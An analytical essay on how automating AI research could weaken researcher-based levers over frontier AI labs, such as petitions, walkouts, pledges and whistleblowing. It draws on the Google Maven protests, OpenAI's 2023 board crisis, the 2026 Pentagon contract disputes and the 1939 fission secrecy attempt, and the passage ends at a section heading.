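# How automating AI research would weaken talent-based levers for governing AI

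## What talent-based levers are and why scarce researchers give them force

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable of the large models behind artificial intelligence (AI) products such as chatbots and coding agents. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data, and researchers who can turn the two into a working system. Anyone who controls one of these inputs has some influence over what the labs do. A government can use computing power as a lever by restricting chip exports. A talent-based lever influences AI development by changing who the researchers are, where they work, or what they agree to do or reveal.

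Talent-based levers appeal partly because they are fast. An employee who objects to a project can say so the same afternoon, while a law may take years. But most of these levers depend on a lab being unable to do without the people involved, and labs are now automating AI research by having AI systems design, build and test new AI systems. How far each lever remains effective depends on why it worked before.

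### What the levers act on

Some levers act on the supply of researchers. A government can use immigration rules to control how many foreign scientists its labs can hire, and it can forbid people under its jurisdiction to work for particular employers. These levers work without persuading anyone, since a researcher who cannot get a visa stays away regardless of what they think of the lab.

Career norms and pledges influence what work researchers choose to do. Norms depend on which jobs professors, friends and advisers treat as respectable, while a pledge is an explicit, usually public promise not to do some kind of work. Each researcher decides separately and can reconsider when a better offer arrives.

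Petitions, walkouts and threats to resign rely on the bargaining power of people already inside a lab. Staff make a demand, and management weighs the consequences of refusing. Whistleblowing relies on what insiders know. An insider tells a regulator, a journalist or the public something the lab would have kept to itself.

### The conditions for force

A lever's force is how much a lab's research slows, or its conduct changes, when someone uses the lever. If the lever works by withdrawing labour or threatening to, its force depends on three conditions, and it can lose that force if any one is not met.

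Talent-based levers have force only if the researchers are hard to replace. A lab that can quickly replace those who leave has little reason to bargain, however many leave.

A talent-based lever also needs enough researchers to act together. Coverage is the share of the relevant researchers who take part in a pledge, boycott or walkout. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 technical staff, of whom 40 know how to run its largest training jobs. If 300 of the others walk out, the next model may still arrive roughly on time, but if only those 40 walk out, it probably won't. For a pledge that aims to stop anyone from building a certain system, the relevant group is wider, because it includes the researchers at every lab that could build it. Researchers who leave one lab can usually join another or found one, which makes a threat to resign credible but a field-wide refusal hard to sustain.

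The remaining condition is that losing researchers must harm the lab before it can adapt. Hiring is slow when the skill takes years to acquire. Moving staff from other teams is quicker, and giving the work to AI agents could be quicker still. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock, as long as the lab has the computing power to run them. With such a system and enough spare chips, a lab would no longer need years to replace researchers who walked out.

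Whistleblowing hardly depends on researchers being scarce. One well-placed witness can be enough, and hiring a replacement does not undo the disclosure. Scarcity also matters little to the power of an employee whose signature an internal safety procedure requires. Both levers depend on people being present and informed, so they would still work at a lab with a hundred applicants for every post. Scarcity does help a little, since a lab will be more reluctant to dismiss a critic it cannot replace.

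Automation can still weaken such levers in another way, because people can only report what they have seen. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate that staff at the leading labs review less than 0.01% of what the AI agents inside those labs do. Employees who are free to speak may therefore have nothing to report. However, Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. If somebody reads the logs, a small number of insiders might in principle know more about the research than a large number do today.

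### The case for governing through researchers

*Researchers United?*, a January 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, makes the case for relying on researchers. It argues that the public and politicians pay too much attention to chief executives, and that AI lab staff regularly do things that are rare elsewhere in Silicon Valley. They have resisted military contracts, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer, and written open letters calling for stronger whistleblower protections. When one company's board dismissed its chief executive, the staff won the executive's return by threatening to quit en masse.

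According to the commentary, talent-based levers get their force from supply and demand. At an ordinary technology company, thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people could fill most roles. By contrast, an "accomplished AI technologist" had once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author adds that this number, which was one person's guess, had since grown as AI research and openly available models spread. Still, by the commentary's account, very few people in early 2025 could push the best models further, and pay reflected this scarcity, with packages of $5 million a year or more for the most sought-after researchers.

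Supply could not quickly catch up because of the skills the work requires. Staff at these labs manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, of a kind nobody has run before. They need a detailed grasp of the hardware and a lot of mathematics, often at doctoral level, which takes years to reach. A lab that loses such people therefore cannot replace them within a quarter. On the conditions above, Brookings makes a strong case that researchers were hard to replace and that losing them would set a lab back for a long time.

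Scarcity gives researchers power, but governing through them makes sense only if they would use it well. The commentary gives several reasons to think they would. Employees hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride invested in past decisions, and have less to gain from raising the share price regardless of the consequences. They know which safeguards would help and which would backfire. They can also act sooner than a legislature, and because building anything new takes many people, a small committed group can affect the outcome. The author would like employees to go further and organise, for instance by electing a representative to the company's board or forming something like the works councils that advise management in some countries.

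This part of the argument is weaker than the part about supply and demand. It rests on the author's impressions and on conversations with people at the labs, who are not neutral about their own importance. In the most dramatic example listed, the return of the dismissed chief executive, staff used their power to support a leader against the board that was supposed to oversee that leader. Whether this was good or bad for safety, the staff were not restraining their boss, so a talent-based lever can be powerful and still have effects its advocates did not intend.

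The commentary also concedes that researchers' influence has limits. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and executives control those budgets. Some researchers have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's course, and others, often with similar ideas, have replaced them.

### A lab that needs fewer people needs less consent

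The commentary ends by forecasting that researchers' power will grow as the technology becomes more powerful, but its own reasoning does not support this. If researchers' power comes from supply and demand, a more valuable technology raises demand for them only until the technology can do the research. After that, the lab has another source of research labor.

Chan and colleagues write that if automation leaves a lab with radically fewer human researchers, a handful of people who face few checks from inside or outside the company could end up deciding whether to develop or release a dangerous capability. The leaders of a lab with 1,000 researchers have to keep most of them willing to do the work, so they must explain a controversial contract at an all-hands meeting and consider who will quit. If 20 people and many AI agents can do the same research, the leaders need to keep only those 20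 willing, and can choose them for their willingness.

A good objection is that partial automation may make the remaining people more valuable. Inputs to research can be complements, each useless without the other, or substitutes, where more of one makes up for less of the other. As long as AI agents need people for some steps, the two are partly complements. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once most of a lab's workflow runs automatically, whatever people still do becomes the bottleneck. They cite Anthropic's finding that sessions of its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. People who can hold up that much machine work have more bargaining power than before, at least for now.

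Two things limit how much this bottleneck helps talent-based levers. First, the lab has a strong reason to remove it, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do so. Second, they write that the decisions still firmly in human hands, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model, belong to chief executives, chief scientists and other senior staff, who are the people petitions are addressed to. Engineers whose work has moved to agents do not gain the bargaining power of these senior staff.

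### The work of a frontier lab, phase by phase

Whether an agent can stand in for a researcher depends on the task. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists what people do in about 1,000 occupations, but its entries for computer scientists are too broad to help here. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty narrower tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

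A single project shows roughly how the phases fit together. A team suspects that a new training method would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the idea deserves the lab's time and computing power. The team then designs an experiment that could settle the question and builds what it needs, mostly code and data. Running the experiment on a large model means keeping thousands of chips working together for days or weeks. The team analyzes the results and reports them, perhaps in a memo to the colleagues who will choose what goes into the next model, and their decision starts the cycle again.

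Deciding depends most heavily on research taste, meaning judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. People have also kept the most control over this phase. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI has taken over each task on a scale from 0 to 5, which Pistillo and colleagues write as automation levels AL0 to AL5. One example from the run phase is watching a training run, spotting problems and getting the run back on course. Chan and colleagues describe the monitoring of large runs as a matter of rules of thumb and improvised fixes. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

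| Level | Role of AI | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the charts, finds the fault and restarts the run. |
| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | An AI tool points out odd-looking charts, and the engineer checks each one. |
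| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | An agent traces the fault and writes a repair. The engineer decides whether to use it and when to restart. |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, and in the morning goes through what it did. |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | Agents look after the run, and no engineer is on call. |

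Epoch AI's staff assigned their ratings by judgment, call them quite subjective, and present the list as a first attempt. They also warn that AI systems may not do research the way people do. If a group of agents has no use for memos, for example, a low rating for memo-writing would be a poor indicator of how close the lab is to full automation.

Levers that work by withdrawing labour weaken considerably between AL3 and AL4. At AL3 a person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces of work, so if the engineers walk out, the run stalls at the first serious fault. At AL4 one supervisor can probably oversee several runs, and a manager might cover for that supervisor for a week. By August 2026 AI led about 26% of Anthropic's research work in this sense, according to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues. At AL5 researchers have no labour left to withdraw.

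A company-wide percentage can mislead in either direction. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be involved in most of a lab's work on average while AI already leads every task in one line of research, from choosing the experiment to writing it up. A walkout could stop the rest of the lab while that line continued, as long as someone stayed to approve the results.

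## Employee pressure: Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2023 and the military-use disputes of 2026

Staff at AI companies have publicly organised against their leaders several times. Google's management gave way in 2018, and OpenAI's board did in 2023. In 2026, when staff at both companies objected to military use of their models, OpenAI's leaders made small concessions and Google's signed the contract anyway. Automating AI research should weaken this lever if the leaders who yielded did so because they could not replace the staff involved, but staff pressure could still work after researchers stop being scarce if those leaders yielded because of bad publicity.

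### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, a programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage so that military analysts could find targets faster. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, to conceal its role. According to Gulf Times, most staff outside the cloud division learned of the deal five months after the signing, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018.

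By early April thousands of employees had signed a letter, printed by IT-Online (2018), asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, which Gulf Times put at roughly 5% of full-time staff. About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, but noted that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway executives.

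On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Pentagon contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Her announcement came about three months after the news of the contract broke and eight weeks after the employees' letter. The work continued for another nine months, and Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

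Google partly met the signers' second demand later in June, when it published its AI principles. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

A shortage of staff is unlikely to explain why Google gave way to the Maven protests. A dozen resignations from a workforce of about 80,000 would not have slowed anything, and 95% of the staff had not signed the protest letter. Stronger evidence comes from earlier that year, when nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate hardware. Insiders described this refusal to Gulf Times as a catalyst for the Maven protests. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive,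 postponed the feature, although it was not technically difficult and Gulf Times observed that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. Agencies handling secret material often want an air gap, and Google needed it for some of its biggest government bids, but its executives apparently preferred delaying it to fighting with the engineers.

Publicity explains more of Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. According to Gizmodo's sources, cited in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The timing also fits. Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but on 31 May The Intercept (2018) published internal emails in which Google's business development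 staff expected $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. Google announced its decision the next morning. Large companies seldom reverse a policy overnight, so the leak probably did not cause the decision by itself, but it ended any hope that the story would fade.

The size of the contract could support either side. Giving up nine or even fifteen million dollars was trivial for Google, but the executives who wanted Maven saw it as a way into much larger defence work, and they went on pursuing some of it. When Google gave up Maven, it was still competing for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It dropped that bid later in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a research scientist who resigned over the 2026 dispute, credits the new principles for that decision. But Google also lacked the security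 certification that Amazon and Microsoft held, so it may have given up a contract it was likely to lose. Investors seem to have played no part. Around the same time, shareholders easily voted down an employee's proposal to tie executive pay to diversity, which gives little reason to think they sided with the dissenters.

Scarcity may also have mattered less directly, through recruitment. The signers warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* reproduces. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend the company to anyone in good faith. Machine-learning specialists had plenty of choice in 2018, so executives might reasonably have feared for recruitment even if they did not fear a walkout. Nobody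 outside management can say how much this influenced them.

Google's staff changed what their employer did, but the Pentagon found a new supplier for Maven, the drone programme, within the year. Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, told staff in early 2019 that another company would take over Maven and run some of the workload on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained.

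Google's weapons commitment lasted six years and eight months. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. That was the same share as in 2018, and this time the signers worked in the lab that builds the models. Google kept the contracts. Management could rewrite the rule that the 2018 protesters had won, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the section on weapons and surveillance from the company's principles. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google justified it by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The company replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise to weigh, case by case, whether the benefits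 of a piece of work substantially outweighed the risks.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The OpenAI dispute moved much faster. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend Altman's allies and OpenAI's investors tried to negotiate his return but failed. Late on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

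On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. About 500 people had signed by that morning, and eventually 738 of roughly 770 employees (96%) did, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

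Threats to resign en masse usually fail because each person has to find another job, and because some colleagues stay and keep the place running. The threat at OpenAI in 2023 was strong because it met three conditions that rarely occur together. Almost all the staff were prepared to leave, Microsoft had offered every one of them a job, and the team could have resumed something close to its old work there within months, because Microsoft already supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models and held a licence to much of its technology.

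Some employees later told reporters that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. That may be true, but the board could not safely assume it.

Investor pressure is the obvious alternative explanation for the board's reversal. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to OpenAI, and other backers also wanted Altman back. Employees had a financial interest too, because the crisis put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and would have let them sell part of their holdings. The order of events suggests that investors could not have forced the reversal alone. They had no seats on the board, and when they pressed it all weekend, it responded by hiring a replacement. It gave in only after the staff letter. The board had also withstood publicity that was at its height from the first evening. Still, Microsoft, the largest investor, was also ready to hire all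 the staff, so the effects of investor pressure and the walkout threat cannot be fully separated.

According to the staff's letter, directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Threatening to ruin the company is unlikely to sway directors who believe that. But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued there without the nonprofit board's oversight. The directors would have lost control without slowing the research, so resisting the staff would have been pointless even by their own standards.

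The most effective action that lab employees have taken to date weakened the oversight of a chief executive, whether or not OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and that Altman's conduct had not required removal.

### The letters of 2026

In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department gave it until 27 February to comply. When Anthropic still refused, the government ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

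Employees at Anthropic's two main rivals took its side. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder reported 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed similar letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

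OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reaction. Staff dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics. Within days Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The result was modest. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that the company had published only part of it.

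Fear of losing researchers is unlikely to have produced even this much. Only around 50 of the early signers worked at OpenAI, which by then employed thousands, and the best-known person to leave did not train models. Customers, meanwhile, were leaving publicly, and Altman apologized for how the deal had looked.

At Google, Alex Turner, the research scientist quoted above, deliberately tried to use the scarcity of top AI researchers as leverage. He reasoned that Pichai would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten stars might be enough, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He then settled on one, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, whose departure Turner thought would be a disaster for the company. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and had spoken up for Anthropic.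 In a day or two, Turner gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Dean to act. If DeepMind was still about as large as in 2024, the signatories made up at most 6% of its staff.

Over several weeks, Turner drafted a 25-page framework of contract terms, under which Dean would appoint a review body to advise on military deals. Executives could overrule it, but would have to disclose having done so in a yearly report to all AI staff. Turner wanted Dean to take the framework to Pichai with an implied threat to leave. Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea of heading the review body. Turner then sent the document to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment.

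One part of the campaign did affect the customer, the Pentagon. On 9 March Dean and other Google researchers signed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. The New York Times reported that month, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests, and that the brief added to their worry that the company might back out again. The Maven protest was therefore still making Google a less attractive supplier eight years later. Employees can have this effect even if they are all replaceable, as long as the staff have won once before. The officials' reluctance delayed the deal at most. It may even have given Google a reason to accept loose terms to prove that it was reliable, but this has not been reported.

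On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai asking Google to refuse all classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on air-gapped classified networks, so its only safeguard would be the military's word. Nine engineers had declined to build this kind of isolation in 2018. Google signed the deal within hours of the letter, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported.

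Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Its contract stated that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

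The number of signatures grew to around a thousand by early May. That is about half of one percent of the workforce of more than 180,000 at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a tenth of the share that signed the Maven letter.

Employees, including Turner, then began to leave. René Mayrhofer, a director and self-described pacifist, resigned in June and complained that there had been no internal debate about the deal (Business Today, 2026). Two DeepMind employees, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using up sick leave and holiday. She told the BBC that she is not allowed, in principle, to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues kept quiet for fear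 of retaliation. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and has strict rules against retaliation. Both statements appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews. It describes the same contract terms as the spring coverage, so six months of resignations had not visibly changed them.

Dean left too, in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the news came minutes after Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and that several other prominent researchers left at the same time. The problems in that headline suggest plenty of other reasons to leave. Turner, who welcomed the departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, concedes that no public information ties it to the Pentagon deal, and adds that Pichai tried to keep Dean.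 If Dean did leave over the contract, he did so more than three months after Google had signed it, when a threat to resign could no longer win concessions.

The idea that one indispensable researcher could stop a deal remains untested. Turner does not know whether Dean threatened to resign before April. He infers from the lack of any binding term that Dean did not, but Turner was a disappointed participant in the events. His account does show a weakness in the strategy, which is that the fewer people a lab depends on, the more the lever depends on whether two or three individuals are willing to use it. Those individuals are likely to be senior, well paid and attached to the lab.

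### Why Google's management held firm

Refusing the Pentagon had become dangerous for Google since Maven. In 2018 it risked some future revenue, but by 2026 it had watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every defence contractor. Turner, in a memo that predicted Google would give in, also pointed to the company's antitrust troubles as a source of pressure. Refusing looked less useful too, because OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had already accepted similar terms.

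Staff were also less able to organise. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told a reporter that after 2018 the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thought layoffs across the industry had left employees with less power, and that companies wanted to move money into AI partly because they believed it might replace engineers. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that automation was shrinking headcounts and making internal pushback harder.

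Those are the impressions of two people who sympathised with the protest, and layoffs can have many causes. But the impressions matter here because employees' bargaining power depends on what managers and staff believe about replacing the staff, so it can fall before any AI system can do the work. An engineer who expects to be laid off in the next round of cuts has a reason to keep quiet.

Publicity differed as well. The two companies make a fairly good comparison because staff made similar demands of both within about two months, over similar contracts. Google had far more signers, and they were more senior, but OpenAI faced the boycott and heavier press coverage, and only OpenAI's leaders apologised or reopened their terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence found it disappointing that Google's deal had not drawn the same public debate. The comparison is imperfect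 because Google signed second, when such contracts had started to look normal, and earns its money from far more than a chatbot that people can cancel. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that the importance of the dissenting staff decides the outcome.

### Scarce people and informed people

Leaders gave way at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023 and, partially, in 2026, but only in 2023 did the outcome depend on staff being hard to replace quickly. If OpenAI's board could have replaced 738 people in a week that November, by hiring or with AI agents, it would have had little reason to take Altman back. If Google could have replaced all 4,000 Maven signers in a week, the newspapers would still have had the contract, the leaked emails and a letter from more than 700 academics, and Greene would still have faced a terrible backlash.

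A board that can run a lab with AI agents can dismiss a chief executive without losing the company, but only if it also controls the chips the agents run on. Automation would therefore have strengthened OpenAI's board in 2023 only if the board had controlled the lab's chips. Those belonged to Microsoft, so the researchers' veto would have passed to Microsoft.

Pressure through publicity, like whistleblowing, depends more on employees being informed than on their being hard to replace. It also requires enough informed employees that a few will talk. Maven became public because employees noticed it and asked questions on message boards. In 2026 Google did not announce the Pentagon deal to its staff, and Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent it, learned of it from a group chat. A lab that needs fewer people will have fewer who might notice such a project, and those who remain will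 tend to be closer to management.

Another reason to be careful about generalizing from these successes is that every military letter concerned who may use a finished model. Unlike the July 2026 employee statement on the pace of AI development, none of them asked a lab to slow its research. Dropping a $9 million contract or rewording a deal costs a company little. Holding back its next model would cost far more, so embarrassment alone is much less likely to make it agree.

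## Researchers' pledges and career norms

People who sign a petition keep working while managers decide how to respond. Researchers who pledge not to do some kind of work can withhold their labour without a manager's consent. But a pledge needs a large share of the relevant researchers to sign at every lab that could do the work, while a petition only has to persuade the leaders of one company. Career norms work in a similar way without signatures.

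### How a pledge is supposed to work

Each researcher who signs a pledge leaves a lab's hiring pool, and the lab hires someone else. Its research slows only once too few people left in the pool can do the work. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* ("From interns on 5,000 a day to pay above 100 million, the scramble for AI talent goes wild") estimated in 2026 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data.

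Suppose 200 people can do the work and each lab needs ten of them. If half sign a pledge to refuse it, the other 100 can still staff ten labs. If 90% sign, the remaining 20 can staff two. More than 95% must sign before no lab can be fully staffed. A smaller pledge might still slow the work, since the people left may be less able and will be more expensive. But the last few people willing to do the job can demand very high salaries, which gives signers a reason to break the pledge.

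Even a pledge that nearly every researcher signs works only until labs can train newcomers who haven't signed or build AI systems that can do the same work. Some proposals make the pledge conditional, so that nobody has to stop until an agreed number of others have signed. This removes the fear of sacrificing a career alone, but it doesn't help if a signer changes their mind after the pledge takes effect, or if nobody at a lab has signed.

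### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried something similar just before the Second World War. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself and release enormous energy if each particle striking a nucleus freed more than one new particle. When he heard in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, he wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from the participants' letters and telegrams in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

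The crucial question was how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. Only two groups were running the experiment that could answer it, Enrico Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Halting publication therefore required very few people, but both groups had to take part. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that physicists in New York might propose a halt, and that he would cable if they did. When no cable came for weeks, the French group assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

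Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to abide by the majority's wish, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. By early April leading physicists in Britain had promised support, Niels Bohr had agreed to go along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington had promised to withhold future papers. Then the French cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and a day or so later that Joliot's opinion was "to publish now", so Columbia gave up. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

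Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. But much of its reasoning concerned whether other groups would also withhold their results, since each group's willingness to do so depended on what it expected of the others. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting the pact, and they could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, Joliot's team would lose the credit and perhaps its funding. An erroneous American news release had also convinced them that the Washington group had already published the key fact. Weart thinks that they might have taken the pact more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

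A second attempt succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, with no government participation. Breit needed only a handful of editors to agree, rather than every laboratory. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so they would not lose credit by waiting. Germany's advance through France had also changed many minds.

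Shortly before that, Columbia had persuaded a furious Fermi to withhold his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Withholding the result worked because nobody in Germany managed to reproduce it. In the spring of 1939, by contrast, two teams had made another discovery within days of each other.

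Breit's censorship did not slow the American physicists who took part in it. They kept sharing their results privately and built the bomb. Withholding results limited who could use them, as Szilard wanted, but a pledge meant to stop a technology altogether must also stop its signers from developing it.

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

In July 2018, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched a pledge that bound its signers' own work. Signers of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support" efforts to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and said they were holding themselves to a high standard in the absence of laws. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed at launch (Future of Life Institute, 2018), including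 Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The number of signatures has since reached 5,218.

Many academics signed the pledge, but few people who make weapons did. The announcement named universities, AI companies and a robotics firm, but no large arms manufacturer. Companies that hadn't signed continued their work. By mid-2025, investors valued Anduril, a US company founded in 2017 to build autonomous military systems, at about $30 billion. The pledge may have kept some talent out of the industry, but not enough to prevent that growth.

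The pledge's definition also seems to leave out systems that do everything except approve a strike, since signers objected to a machine deciding to take a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that by 2026 the US military could choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out within Project Maven, the programme that Google's staff had protested against. With this software, 20 people can do targeting work that used to need a much larger staff. The newsletter says fully autonomous AI weapons are not currently in use, but few people would credit the pledge with that, since armed forces have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that chooses its own targets.

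Musk and DeepMind both signed the pledge. In 2026, Musk's company xAI and DeepMind's parent, Google, accepted Pentagon contracts that allow broad military use of their models. Nobody has the job of interpreting the pledge, so Musk and DeepMind can decide for themselves whether selling a general-purpose model to an army counts as "support" for autonomous weapons. The pledge was still of some use to critics inside Google, because Jeff Dean had signed it and Alex Turner could remind him of his public promise. But moral pressure on one person is a much weaker constraint than a shortage of weapons engineers.

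### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

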